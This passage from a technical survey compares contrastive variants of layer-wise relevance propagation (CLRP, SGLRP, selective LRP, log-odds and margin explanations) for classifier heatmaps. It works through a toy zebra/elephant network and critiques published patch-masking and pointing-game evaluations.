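For the zebra, the gradients at stripes, legs and trunk are 1, 1 and −0.5. Guided backpropagation sets the trunk's gradient to zero, so stripe edges, hooves and grey skin get 1, 1 and 0.25. The true gradient for grey skin is −0.25, so deleting the negative signal at the trunk gives grey skin the wrong sign. The z+ rule causes the same error. According to Xiao and Duan, SLRP uses the gradient of the target's output itself, so its gate for grey skin takes the route through the trunk into account.

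Discarding negative information during backpropagation tends to make heatmaps less specific to a class. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation* (2020) compares saliency maps for different classes and finds that the methods that aggregate only positive values are not class-sensitive, while Grad-CAM, which does not restrict itself to positive values, is. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights of upper layers, guided backpropagation, LRP and several other modified backpropagation methods failed their test, and only DeepLIFT passed. SLRP did not exist at the time. Its gates depend on the true gradient and hence on the upper weights, so its heatmaps should react more to such a change than those of the z+ rule, but this is only a prediction.

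### An unrelated method with the same name

Huber, Schiller and André use "selective" for a different method in *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019). They wanted simpler heatmaps for agents that play Atari games, partly because people tend to prefer explanations that pick out specific evidence over complete lists of causes. In most of the convolutional layers, each neuron passes all its relevance to the input that contributed most to it. The fully connected layers use the z+ rule. The step down to the pixels also uses it, since following only the largest contribution there gave very sparse heatmaps.

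If the added layer in the zebra example were convolutional, the legs neuron would pass all its relevance to hooves, which contribute 2.5 of its 3 units, and none to grey skin. It would do this for both the elephant and the zebra, because the choice depends only on activations and weights. The method uses no gradients and conserves relevance. It also doesn't change the initial relevance, so one could combine it with the CLRP1 or SGLRP start.

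The agents' networks do compare actions, because they estimate an action's value as the value of the current situation plus the action's advantage, minus the average advantage of all actions. Suppose the situation has value 3 and three actions have advantages 4, 1 and 1. The average advantage is 2, so the first action's value is 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. Huber and colleagues give 3 units of relevance to the situation and 2 to the first action's advantage. A term-by-term split would instead give that advantage 2.67 and each of the other two −0.33, much like the penalties in CLRP1. Huber and colleagues avoid negative relevance because they want to show only evidence for the chosen action.

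Huber and colleagues compared the method with the z+ rule on frames from three games. In the driving game Enduro, the z+ rule marked the cars and the edges of the road, while the selective version marked only the cars just ahead of the player. In Ms. Pac-Man, the z+ rule marked a very large area, which the selective version narrowed to the player's surroundings. In Space Invaders, the selective version marked the outer aliens, which the agent can hit, and left out the obstacles that shield the player. They took this as a hint that the obstacles may be unnecessary for an optimal strategy. The evidence for that is weak, because the z+ rule did give the obstacles relevance, and a rule that follows only the largest contribution can drop an important input whose contribution is second largest.

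Keeping only the 42 highest values of the z+ heatmap reproduced much of the selective heatmap for Space Invaders, but the same threshold removed the player's position in Ms. Pac-Man. Huber and colleagues also object that deleting relevance breaks conservation, so the heatmaps are no longer proportional to the predictions and are harder to compare. The same objection applies to SLRP if it deletes the shares of closed neurons.

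## Explaining a margin or the log-odds instead of one logit

Plain LRP divides up a number that the network computes, such as the zebra's logit of 5. The CLRP1 and SGLRP values add up to zero before clipping, so it is harder to say what they divide. We can also choose the quantity to explain first, then find the initial relevance it requires. The candidates are the target's logit, its probability, its margin over a rival (the target's logit minus the rival's) and its log-odds, the logarithm of $p_t/(1-p_t)$.

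### Four quantities for one zebra

The table below shows each hidden neuron's activation in the zebra example multiplied by the gradient of each quantity. For a logit, this product is the neuron's LRP-0 relevance.

| Quantity | Value for the zebra | Stripes, legs, trunk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5 | (2, 3, 0) | 5 |
| Probability | 0.721 | (0.402, 0.019, −0.191) | 0.230 |
| Margin over the elephant | 1 | (2, 0, −1) | 1 |
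| Log-odds | 0.951 | (2, 0.095, −0.953) | 1.142 |

The logit is the usual choice. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), which applies LRP to text classifiers, justifies this on the grounds that using the logit explains the class "in isolation from other classes".

The values for the logit and the margin add up exactly because both quantities are linear in the last hidden layer. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* notes that in a purely linear network, LRP gives the same values as removing one input at a time and recording the change. That holds here too. Removing the legs lowers the zebra's logit by 3 and leaves its margin over the elephant at 1.

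The explanation of a margin depends on which rival class is chosen. The zebra's margin over the car is 4, with values (2, 2, 0), so legs contribute half of it, whereas they contribute nothing to the margin over the elephant.

The probability depends on every rival, but it flattens out near 0 and 1. With 10 added to the zebra's bias, removing the stripes would lower its probability only from 0.99998 to 0.99987. The log-odds also depend on every rival, but they don't flatten out. They would still fall by 2, as they do without the extra bias. A fall of 2 divides the odds by about 7.4, whatever the starting probability. Their values are only approximate, since removing the neurons one at a time lowers the zebra's log-odds by 2 for the first and 0.265 for the second, and raises them by 0.922 for the third.

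### The log-odds as a soft minimum

To apply LRP to the log-odds, we need to write them as layers of a network. Dividing $p_t$ by $1-p_t$ cancels the softmax denominator:

$$\eta_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \log\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{n\ne t} e^{z_n}} = -\log\sum_{n \ne t} e^{-(z_t - z_n)}.$$

The right-hand side contains only the target's margins over the other classes. It is a soft minimum, a smooth function that stays close to the smallest margin when the others are much larger. The zebra's margins are 1 and 4, and their soft minimum is 0.951. The soft minimum falls further below the smallest margin when many margins are equal, so a target that leads each of 998 other classes by 10 has log-odds of 3.1.

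We can therefore add two layers on top of the last hidden layer. The first has one neuron for each rival $n$, which uses weights $w_{it} - w_{in}$ to compute the margin over that rival. The second takes the soft minimum of these margins. LRP then runs back through both layers.

*From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019) uses a soft-minimum layer of this kind to explain why a data point belongs to one cluster and not to competing ones. It derives the propagation rule by deep Taylor decomposition, with a root point that shifts all the inputs by the same amount. Applied to the margins, the rule gives rival $n$ the relevance

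$$R_n = \alpha_n\, \eta_t, \qquad \alpha_n = \frac{e^{-(z_t - z_n)}}{\sum_{k \ne t} e^{-(z_t - z_k)}}.$$

The nearest competitor gets the most relevance, and the rule conserves the total. Multiplying the numerator and denominator of $\alpha_n$ by $e^{z_t}$ shows that these are the same weights SGLRP gives the other classes.

The zebra's log-odds are 0.951, of which the margin over the elephant receives 0.906 (95.3%) and the margin over the car receives 0.045. Using LRP-0 for the last step gives 1.835 to stripes, 0.023 to legs and −0.906 to trunk, which add up to the log-odds, up to rounding.

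The values in the first table come from a slightly different rule, which gives each margin neuron its value times its weight, $\alpha_n (z_t - z_n)$. This is input times gradient for the soft minimum. The results, (2, 0.095, −0.953), sum to 1.142, which is more than the log-odds, so this rule does not conserve relevance.

That sacrifice seems worthwhile for a classifier. The elephant's log-odds are −1.018, and its margins are −1 over the zebra and 3 over the car. The conservative rule gives both margins negative relevance, even though the margin over the car is positive, and it assigns the legs −0.012. But removing the legs would lower the elephant's log-odds by 0.109, so their relevance should be positive. Input times gradient assigns them 0.036.

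The conservative rule also leaves the heatmap blank when the target's probability is one half, because the log-odds are then zero. It can be unstable too. If a target leads two rivals by 0.01 each, its log-odds are −0.683, and LRP-0 divides each rival's half of the log-odds by a margin of 0.01. Every contribution then changes sign and grows 34 times larger. Input times gradient avoids this because the small margin cancels.

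*Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) extends the approach to support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers by first rewriting them as neural networks. For support vector machines, it adds a stiffness parameter $\beta$ to the exponents. A large $\beta$ sends all the relevance to the extreme input, and a small one spreads it almost evenly. If we multiply each margin in the formula for $\alpha_n$ by $\beta$, a $\beta$ near zero gives every rival the same weight, as in CLRP1, and a very large $\beta$ gives all the weight to the strongest rival. The weights follow the network's probabilities only when $\beta = 1$.

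### How SGLRP relates to the log-odds

The probability is a function of the log-odds, $p_t = 1/(1+e^{-\eta_t})$, and its derivative is $p_t(1-p_t)$. From $\eta_t = z_t - \log\sum_{n\ne t} e^{z_n}$, the gradient of the log-odds is 1 for the target's logit and $-\alpha_n$ for every other logit. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_c} = p_t(1-p_t)\,\frac{\partial \eta_t}{\partial z_c}.$$

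The left-hand side is SGLRP's initial relevance, so that initial relevance equals the gradient of the log-odds times a positive number. For the zebra, the initial relevance is 0.201 × (1, −0.953, −0.047). Because the backward pass is linear in the initial relevance, starting from either vector produces the same heatmap after rescaling, whatever the propagation rules.

Starting from the gradient of the log-odds gives a different result from propagating the log-odds themselves through the two added layers. Rescaled so that stripes have the value 1, SGLRP gives (1, −0.40, −0.60), whereas the log-odds pass with input times gradient gives (1, 0.05, −0.48). The value for legs changes sign because the log-odds pass subtracts amounts instead of shares. Apart from the constant 0.201, the log-odds pass matches the corrected version of SGLRP, which multiplies each entry of the start by $z_n$.

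The log-odds pass also has the corrected version's weakness, since the pattern common to all classes remains under the z+ rule. Unlike SGLRP, it therefore needs lower-layer rules that preserve the differences between classes, such as a composite.

### Same probabilities, different explanations

Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities but can change the explanation of a single logit, as the earlier change to the trunk's weights showed. Wang and Wang use this to argue against single-logit explanations. In a linear model, raising one feature's weight by $\delta$ for every class can give that feature any contribution without changing any prediction.

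A contrast can remove the added amount. If we add any function $g(x)$ of the input to every logit, the gradient of each logit gains $\nabla g$. For a combination of logits with coefficients $r_c$,

$$\sum_c r_c \nabla(z_c + g) = \sum_c r_c \nabla z_c + \Big(\sum_c r_c\Big)\nabla g.$$

The last term is zero if the coefficients sum to zero, as they do for a margin, the log-odds and the probability. Multiplying by the input doesn't change this, so $g$ doesn't affect input times gradient for any such contrast, provided the coefficients depend only on the probabilities.

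The z+ rule has no such guarantee. In the variant where the trunk has a weight of −0.5 to zebra and 0.5 to elephant, plain LRP with the z+ rule gives (1.6, 2.4, 0) for the zebra and (0, 3, 1) for the elephant, a difference of (1.6, −0.6, −1). Adding 1 to the trunk's weight to every class doesn't change the probabilities, but the heatmaps become (2, 3, 1) and (0, 3, 3), and their difference becomes (2, 0, −2). The legs no longer count against the zebra, although nothing about them has changed. With LRP-0, the difference is (2, 0, −2) both times. The z+ difference changes because the rule discards the trunk's contribution to the zebra when it is negative, but counts it once the added weight makes it positive.

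CLRP1 can react even more strongly, because it subtracts percentage shares. Adding 1 to all the trunk's output weights in the original example has this effect on the elephant's explanation:

| Elephant as target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Plain LRP | (0, 3, 1) | (0, 3, 3) |
| Log-odds, input times gradient | (−1.964, 0.036, 1) | (−1.964, 0.036, 1) |
| CLRP1 before clipping | (−0.8, −0.2, 1) | (−0.857, 0.714, 0.143) |

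The clipped CLRP1 heatmap showed only the trunk before the change and now shows mostly the legs. The added 2 units don't cancel because they are two sevenths of the zebra's new logit, a third of the elephant's and two thirds of the car's.

Subtracting the weights first avoids the problem. In the log-odds construction, the added $\delta$ cancels in $w_{it} - w_{in}$ before any rule applies, and the rules in the lower layers don't use the output weights. The explanation therefore doesn't depend on $\delta$, even with the z+ rule on the margin neurons.

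### The case for the logit

The invariance argument shows that a logit contains a part common to all classes, which doesn't affect the probabilities. How much this matters in practice depends on how large that part is in a trained network, and there is a reason to expect it to be small. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to logit $c$ is $p_c - y_c$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. These derivatives add up to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of a hidden neuron's output weights from its random initial value.

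If that sum is close to zero, the neuron contributes little to the average logit, so its contribution to the target's logit is already a comparison with the average class. This would also explain why subtracting the average of the other classes barely changes gradient-based heatmaps. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the z+ rule, which discards the negative weights that make the sum small.

Lerma and Lucas's practical argument for logits is that gradients of a nearly certain probability tend to vanish. This problem doesn't apply to the target's log-odds, whose derivative with respect to the target logit is always 1.

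Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, gives an example in which explaining a single logit also shows a comparison between classes. He explains the score of the correct class on handwritten digits and finds positive relevance on two horizontal bars of background beside a "3". He interprets these as places where different pixel values would probably turn the digit into an "8". The network has learned that empty space there supports "3", and the explanation shows this without assigning any relevance to the output for "8".

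Montavon's second example shows what a contrast could lose. VGG-16 gives a street photograph a logit of 11.0 for "castle", 9.5 for "church", 9.4 for "monastery" and 9.0 for "bell cote", with "street sign" and "traffic light" at 7.1. When he starts from the castle logit alone, the heatmap follows the castle's outline and assigns negative relevance to a traffic sign and a roof. The negative relevance comes from his composite of rules, not from the initial relevance.

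With the log-odds, church, monastery and bell cote would account for about 80% of the penalty from the nine strongest rivals, so the result would mainly explain why the network predicts a castle rather than a church. Walls and towers could receive almost no relevance, though they are probably much of the reason the network recognises such a building at all. Wang and Wang conclude that logit explanations localise objects better and that explanations of the probability focus more on the contrast, so the choice should depend on what the user wants to know.

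### Mean, maximum and weighted contrast

Wang and Wang compare three ways to subtract other classes. Mean contrast gives each other class the weight $1/(N-1)$, maximum contrast subtracts only the highest-scoring other class, and weighted contrast uses the weights $\alpha_n$. They prove that, for gradients and several related methods, weighted contrast is equivalent to explaining the probability, so one backward pass is enough.

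Wang and Wang's first test slightly changed the pixels of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, in the direction given by the sign of each explanation, and measured nine networks before and after. Weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the accuracy the most. Changes in the logit didn't track changes in either. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test with newer weights and also found that weighted and maximum contrast raised the probability and accuracy, while the original gradient and mean contrast raised the logit. They learned from Wang and Wang that the limit on each pixel's change had been 0.003, not the published 0.001.

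This outcome follows largely from the test's design. To first order, moving every pixel by the sign of a quantity's gradient is the fastest way to increase that quantity. Weighted contrast is the gradient of the probability up to a positive factor, so it should raise the probability most, and the logit's gradient should raise the logit most. The test confirms that the probability and the logit respond to different changes in the image, but it can't establish which is better to explain.

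The second test used Grad-CAM and a method that multiplies activations by gradients, on VGG-16 networks fine-tuned to distinguish similar birds, aircraft, foods, flowers or cars. Wang and Wang selected images whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They blurred all but the regions with positive values, or all but those with negative values, and measured the probability of each of the top two classes relative to the other. The table gives the second class's relative probability with Grad-CAM, including the repetition by Eriksson and colleagues.

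| Images | Before | Positive kept, logit | Positive kept, weighted | Negative kept, logit | Negative kept, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Food | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
| Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0.102 |
| Birds, repeated | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

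Keeping only the regions that weighted contrast marks as positive makes the second class clearly more probable than the first, while keeping only the negative regions reduces its probability to nearly zero. When the logit is explained instead, the second class becomes more probable even if only the regions marked as negative remain. Part of that increase may come from the blurring, since destroying most of the evidence for either class should push the relative probability towards one half.

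The measure also favours contrast, because the relative probability of two classes depends only on the margin between them, but it still shows how misleading a logit heatmap can be when trying to understand a mistake. In one photograph of a black-footed albatross, the network gave the correct class a probability of 0.221 and northern fulmar 0.731. Blurring the regions that Grad-CAM marked as negative for the albatross lowered its probability to below 0.05, while blurring those that weighted contrast marked as negative raised it to 0.835.

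The quantitative results were easier to reproduce than the heatmaps. Eriksson and colleagues found much larger negative areas in the original Grad-CAM heatmaps than Wang and Wang had shown. They attributed this to an undocumented difference in how the two teams drew the heatmaps. Their extension to XGradCAM, a variant that weights gradients by activations, gave similar results. A modified version of FullGrad produced only negative values, so contrast between regions appeared only after normalisation.

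None of these tests used the z+ rule. Wang and Wang describe LRP as equivalent to input times gradient in ReLU networks, which is true of LRP-0 but not of the rules that CLRP and SGLRP usually use. The results therefore support contrast as a goal more than they support any particular LRP variant.

### Margins, background shapes and language models

Recent work on image classifiers often explains the margin between a class and one chosen rival class. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), for example, compares the blue grosbeak with a lookalike bird, the grandala, to highlight the details that distinguish them.

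Annamalai and RamaParvathy (2026), in *SACX*, use three maps to explain why a network chose one class over a rival class. The first is the predicted class's ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap, and the second shows the negative part of the rival's map. The third marks locations where the rival's expected features are missing, judged by similarity to stored prototypes of that class. They acknowledge that the maps don't add up to the margin and that their combined contrast map is mathematically the same as the existing Contrastive Grad-CAM map.

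Splitting the margin this way can hide the comparison between the classes. In the zebra example, the first map would be (2, 3, 0) and the second would be empty, because no neuron has a negative weight to elephant. Legs would rank first, although they contribute nothing to the zebra's margin over the elephant.

The map of missing features shows evidence that LRP's usual rules miss in the hidden layers, where inactive neurons receive no relevance regardless of the initial relevance. If a photograph shows no trunk, the trunk neuron is inactive, yet the missing trunk may be the best reason for rejecting "elephant". To test the map, Annamalai and RamaParvathy inserted the rival's features at the locations it ranked highest. On a fine-tuned ResNet-50, this raised the rival's logit by 0.41 more than random placement on bird photographs and by 1.29 more on Pascal VOC. On a frozen DINOv2 network,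 the features lowered the rival's logit wherever they were inserted, though least at the top-ranked locations.

LRP can also help train a classifier. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, compute heatmaps during training and penalise both positive and negative relevance in the background. They tested this by adding a square, triangle or circle to the background of each training image, depending on its class. On three dog breeds, an ordinary classifier had an average F1 score across classes of 0.926 on test images with matching shapes, 0.419 without shapes and 0.071 with misleading shapes. Their classifier scored about 0.55 in all three cases. On chest X-rays, their classifier scored 0.775 in all three cases, while the ordinary one fell from 0.775 to 0.195.

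Bassi and colleagues describe their heatmaps as explaining the classifier's score for a given class. But a background shape could raise a class's probability by lowering a rival's logit without changing the class's own logit, and a heatmap of that one logit would miss the shape. Penalising the heatmaps of all the classes would cover this case, and starting from the log-odds should reveal the shape in a single pass.

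For language models, the target class is usually the next token, a word or part of a word, and the output layer has a logit for every token in the vocabulary. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extends LRP to transformers and tests it on models including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b. It makes the initial relevance proportional to the model's output, so relevance values inside the network keep a scale related to that output. In one example, the researchers use LRP to find the neuron responsible for the word "Arctic". They change the output to "Desert" or "Candy Store" by switching that neuron off and activating others.

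Starting from the logit for "Arctic" gives relevance to everything that supports the word, including context that would support "Desert" just as well. With LRP-0 at the output layer, explaining the margin between the two words means starting with the logit of "Arctic" and the negative of the logit of "Desert". Starting with 1 and −1 would subtract each input's shares of the two logits, as SGLRP does, instead of the amounts it contributes to them. The rules in AttnLRP are linear in the relevance they receive, so one backward pass is enough for both words.

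The rules for attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token in a transformer draws on the others, affect what such a contrast can reveal. According to *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, an earlier variant called CP-LRP treats the attention weights as fixed and passes relevance only through the content being combined. If "Arctic" gets a higher logit than the alternative because one word in the prompt directed the model's attention to another, CP-LRP can't assign the first word relevance for that effect, whatever the initial relevance. AttnLRP can, because it divides relevance between the attention weights and the content.

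## How the heatmaps compare in tests

Much of the evidence for CLRP and SGLRP consists of heatmaps that researchers judged by eye. The two papers that introduced these methods also report numerical tests on ImageNet photographs. One test, patch masking, covers the spot with the highest relevance and measures how much the target's score falls. The other, the pointing game, checks whether the relevance lies on the target object.

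### Masking the most relevant patch

Gu and colleagues made a heatmap for the true class of each of the 50,000 validation photographs. They then masked a 9 by 9 pixel patch of the photograph where the heatmap peaked, as they did for the hidden neurons in the toyshop picture. The score is the average fall in the activation of the true class's output neuron. Since the patch covers only 0.16% of the picture, the score depends entirely on where the heatmap peaks.

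A test of this size required faster software. The existing LRP code took 30 seconds per heatmap on VGG16, or about 17 days for 50,000 photographs. Gu and colleagues' GPU version took 0.18 seconds per heatmap, or two and a half hours in total.

| Heatmap | Drop on AlexNet | Drop on VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.0766 | 0.0809 |
| Plain LRP | 0.1624 | 0.3713 |
| Gradient | 0.1716 | 0.3760 |
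| CLRP1 | 0.2093 | 0.3844 |
| CLRP2 | 0.2030 | 0.3913 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.1843 | 0.4480 |

On AlexNet, the drop for CLRP1 is 29% larger than for plain LRP. On VGG16, it is only 3.5% larger for CLRP1 and 5.4% larger for CLRP2. Even the ordinary gradient does slightly better than plain LRP on both networks, and CLRP1 beats the gradient on VGG16 by less than 0.01.

Guided backpropagation scores best on VGG16 by a wide margin, although Gu and colleagues describe its heatmaps as not class-discriminative. A method can therefore do very well on this test without separating classes. The labelled object is usually the most prominent thing in an ImageNet photograph, so a heatmap that peaks on a sensitive part of the most prominent object will score well whichever class it is meant to explain. The AlexNet result suggests that CLRP finds better spots than plain LRP on that network, but the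 VGG16 result is weak evidence for any conclusion.

Iwana and colleagues repeated the test on VGG16 with patches 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 pixels wide, measuring the softmax probability of the true class. Their charts show that masking the peak of the SGLRP heatmap lowered this probability more than masking the peak of the plain LRP or CLRP heatmap at every patch size. Masking the Guided Grad-CAM peak lowered it slightly more than masking the SGLRP peak when patches were at least 5 pixels wide.

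Iwana and colleagues recognised that testing with the true class mostly measures whether a method can find the most salient object, so they repeated the test with the network's second most probable class as the target. SGLRP then had the largest drop at every patch size, and Guided Grad-CAM fell behind even CLRP. Masking the peak of the plain LRP heatmap, or a random spot, made the second class more probable. They think this happened because those spots lay on the object of the first class.

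The second test measures class discrimination better, but the second most probable class often isn't a second object in the image. For the photograph of a castle that Montavon used, VGG-16's second most probable class was "church". In such cases, a heatmap scores well if it highlights what makes the building look more like a church than a castle.

### A drop in the logit or in the probability

Gu and colleagues define a class's score as its activation before softmax, so their drops are presumably in logits. Iwana and colleagues measured probabilities. The choice can decide which method wins, as the zebra example shows if we remove the hidden neuron with the highest relevance instead of masking a patch:

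| Target | Heatmap | Neuron removed | Drop in logit | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | Plain LRP | Legs | 3 | 0.056 |
| Zebra | CLRP1 or SGLRP | Stripes | 2 | 0.462 |
| Elephant | Plain LRP | Legs | 3 | 0.021 |
| Elephant | CLRP1 or SGLRP | Trunk | 1 | 0.148 |

Plain LRP does best for both animals when the test measures the logit, while CLRP1 and SGLRP do best for both when it measures the probability. Both measures are reasonable, since plain LRP divides up the logit and the contrastive methods are designed to find what sets the target apart. But a test that measures the probability suits a method whose initial relevance is the gradient of that probability, much as Wang and Wang's pixel-changing test suited weighted contrast.

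Masking can also raise the second class's score because the score is a probability. If masking a patch lowers the castle's logit by 2 and the church's by 1, the church becomes more probable, even though the patch contained evidence for it. A rise therefore doesn't prove that the patch was irrelevant to the second class.

If Gu and colleagues did measure logits, CLRP outperformed plain LRP on a measure that should favour plain LRP. A likely reason is that the z+ rule identifies the logit's largest contributions less reliably in a deep network than in the three-neuron example. Plain LRP also did worse than the ordinary gradient, which is consistent with this explanation.

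CLRP1 and SGLRP also tie in the table, although their heatmaps differ on the elephant's legs. Patch masking uses only the heatmap's peak, so differences elsewhere don't affect the result.

### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues introduced the original pointing game with contrastive excitation backpropagation. A heatmap scores a hit if its highest value lies on the target object. This is too easy on ImageNet, where always pointing at the centre of the photograph achieves what Gu and colleagues call surprisingly high accuracy.

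They therefore made the game harder. They kept only the brightest part of each heatmap, which held a chosen percentage of its "energy" (the sum of its pixel values), and counted a photograph as a hit only if all of the remaining area lay inside the object's bounding box. CLRP1 and CLRP2 were consistently much more accurate than plain LRP on both AlexNet and VGG16. Guided backpropagation was again better on VGG16 when the threshold was high enough to leave only the brightest pixels.

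Iwana and colleagues define "energy level" and "accuracy" differently. Their energy level is a percentage of the number of positive pixels, regardless of their values. Their accuracy is the fraction of the remaining pixels that lie inside the box.

Suppose a heatmap has four positive pixels with values 6, 2, 1.2 and 0.8, and only the third lies outside the box. At an energy level of 75%, Gu and colleagues would keep the first two pixels, which hold 80% of the total, and count a hit. Iwana and colleagues would keep three of the four pixels, two of which are hits, for an accuracy of 0.67. Scores from the two papers therefore can't be pooled or compared, even at the same energy level.

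Iwana and colleagues may not have computed what their formula describes. They report near-zero accuracy for random points at every energy level, but the bounding boxes in ImageNet are large. When Kohlbrenner and colleagues gave every pixel equal relevance, about 55% of the relevance fell inside the box, so random points should be hits about half the time. One would expect near-zero accuracy if all the remaining points had to lie inside the box, so the code may have followed Gu and colleagues' definition of a hit.

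In their charts, SGLRP is more accurate than plain LRP and CLRP. Guided Grad-CAM is more accurate than SGLRP at energy levels below 67% and less accurate from 67% up. The brightest parts of Guided Grad-CAM's heatmaps were therefore better placed, but SGLRP's faint relevance stayed closer to the object.

Both versions of the game probably give contrastive heatmaps an advantage over plain LRP that has little to do with class. Under the z+ and bounded rules, plain LRP gives most pixels some positive relevance, whereas clipping removes a large part of a contrastive heatmap. Suppose a plain heatmap has 50,000 positive pixels and a contrastive one has 20,000. At Iwana and colleagues' 67% level, 33,500 pixels of the plain heatmap must fall inside the box, but only 13,400 of the contrastive one. A useful control would be to subtract a constant from every pixel of the plain heatmap and clip the result,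 choosing the constant so that both heatmaps have the same number of positive pixels. Neither paper reports this control. The problem matters less for comparing SGLRP with CLRP, since both methods clip.

Another weakness of bounding boxes is that they mark where the object is, not what the network used. If a network recognises boats partly by the water around them, an accurate heatmap loses points for marking the water. The boxes can also hide mistakes. SGLRP removed the spider from the heatmap for "spider web", but the spider is inside the web's box, so the pointing game doesn't test whether removing it was right.

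### Photographs with several labelled objects

Other researchers mostly test CLRP as a baseline for a newer method. Their tests have the advantage of using photographs from Pascal VOC and COCO, which often show several labelled objects.

In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Relative Sectional Propagation*, Nam, Choi and Lee (2020) accept that contrast removes what classes have in common, but object that contrastive heatmaps often leave positive or negative relevance on backgrounds and watermarks. This is expected when a value shows only whether one class's share of relevance is larger than another's, because even two tiny shares of a watermark can differ.

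Their own method, relative sectional propagation (RSP), contrasts the classes at the last convolutional layer instead of the output:

- For each class, it multiplies every activation by the average gradient of its channel, as Grad-CAM does, and keeps the positive results.
- It subtracts the maps of the other predicted classes, which Nam and colleagues call hostile, from the target's map.
- At each position, it deletes values whose sign disagrees with the total over all channels, because they would later cancel relevance that belongs there.
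- It propagates the positive and negative parts separately. In each layer it also subtracts an equal small amount from all active neurons, which turns relevance near zero negative.

*Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation* (Nam and Lee, 2022) followed this with a method later renamed Attribution Equilibrium. It also starts from activations multiplied by average gradients, but keeps both positive and negative values for the target class alone. It scales these so their totals are equal in size, with an option to increase the positive part. When propagating relevance back towards the input, it uses the absolute values of the weights. It also gives some positive relevance to every active neuron and some negative relevance to inactive ones.

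Both papers use the original pointing game with networks trained on VOC or COCO. The table combines their results for all labelled classes. In each cell, the first number is for all photographs and the second for the difficult ones, where the object is small and another class is present.

| Method | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.735 / 0.520 | 0.785 / 0.623 | 0.377 / 0.304 | 0.437 / 0.374 |
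| The same with contrast | 0.766 / 0.634 | 0.857 / 0.741 | 0.472 / 0.417 | 0.536 / 0.485 |
| Contrastive LRP | 0.719 / 0.521 | 0.852 / 0.779 | 0.434 / 0.388 | 0.533 / 0.479 |
| Relevance-CAM | 0.640 / 0.510 | 0.746 / 0.569 | 0.395 / 0.328 | 0.434 / 0.369 |
| RSP, other predicted classes | 0.849 / 0.712 | 0.859 / 0.749 | 0.540 / 0.479 | 0.558 / 0.504 |
| RSP, all other classes | 0.785 / 0.627 | 0.891 / 0.777 | 0.475 / 0.418 | 0.545 / 0.488 |
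| Attribution Equilibrium | 0.878 / 0.758 | 0.897 / 0.797 | 0.553 / 0.498 | 0.578 / 0.527 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.866 / 0.740 | 0.903 / 0.823 | 0.542 / 0.490 | 0.573 / 0.523 |

The first two rows test contrast most directly because both use the z+ rule. Contrast improves the score in all eight comparisons, by about 0.11 or 0.12 on difficult photographs and by 0.03 to 0.10 overall. It does less to improve the extent of the heatmap, which Nam and colleagues measured by how well the relevance above the heatmap's mean overlapped with the bounding box. For VGG-16 on all VOC photographs, the overlap was 0.46 without contrast and 0.45 with it, though for ResNet-50 on difficult photographs it rose from 0.45 to 0.56.

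Contrastive LRP has mixed results. On VOC with VGG-16, it does no better than ordinary excitation backpropagation, but on ResNet-50 it does much better. The table has no row for plain LRP because Nam and Lee left out methods whose heatmaps hardly depend on the class. Excitation backpropagation is only a rough substitute for plain LRP, because Nam and Lee took each method's heatmap from the layer its designers had chosen. This choice may also affect the result for Relevance-CAM, which starts from the CLRP1 values. Relevance-CAM beat Grad-CAM in its own paper but does far worse than Grad-CAM here.

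Grad-CAM does better than contrastive LRP in every column. Its heatmaps are much coarser, but this doesn't lower its score because the pointing game depends only on the position of one point.

CLRP1 and SGLRP differ in which classes they penalise, and the two RSP rows give some evidence on which choice works better. Subtracting only the other predicted classes works better on VGG-16, as one would expect from the argument for SGLRP. Subtracting all other classes works better on VOC with ResNet-50. Nam and colleagues suggest that ResNet tends to classify objects independently and reacts more to unlabelled objects, which RSP can't subtract if it uses only predicted classes and the network doesn't predict theirs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the version that subtracts all other classes also replaces the gradient-based starting map with one from contrastive excitation backpropagation.

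Neither paper includes SGLRP. A network that can give one photograph several labels usually scores each label separately, without a softmax over the classes, so SGLRP's weights have no direct counterpart there. CLRP1 can still be used on such a network because it needs only the logits.

### Too much positive relevance

Nam and Lee also counted positive pixels. On VOC with VGG-16, contrastive LRP left 46% of the picture positive, compared with 12.5% for Attribution Equilibrium. On ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, they measured the ratio of relevance outside the outline to relevance inside it, where lower is better. With VGG, contrastive LRP scored 0.979 and Attribution Equilibrium 0.456.

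These numbers support the complaint that stray relevance appears in the background. They don't prove that the more compact heatmap is more faithful to the network, because Attribution Equilibrium is designed to push weak relevance below zero at every layer. An object's outline has the same limitation as a bounding box, and Nam and Lee acknowledge that different parts of an object may not matter equally to the network.

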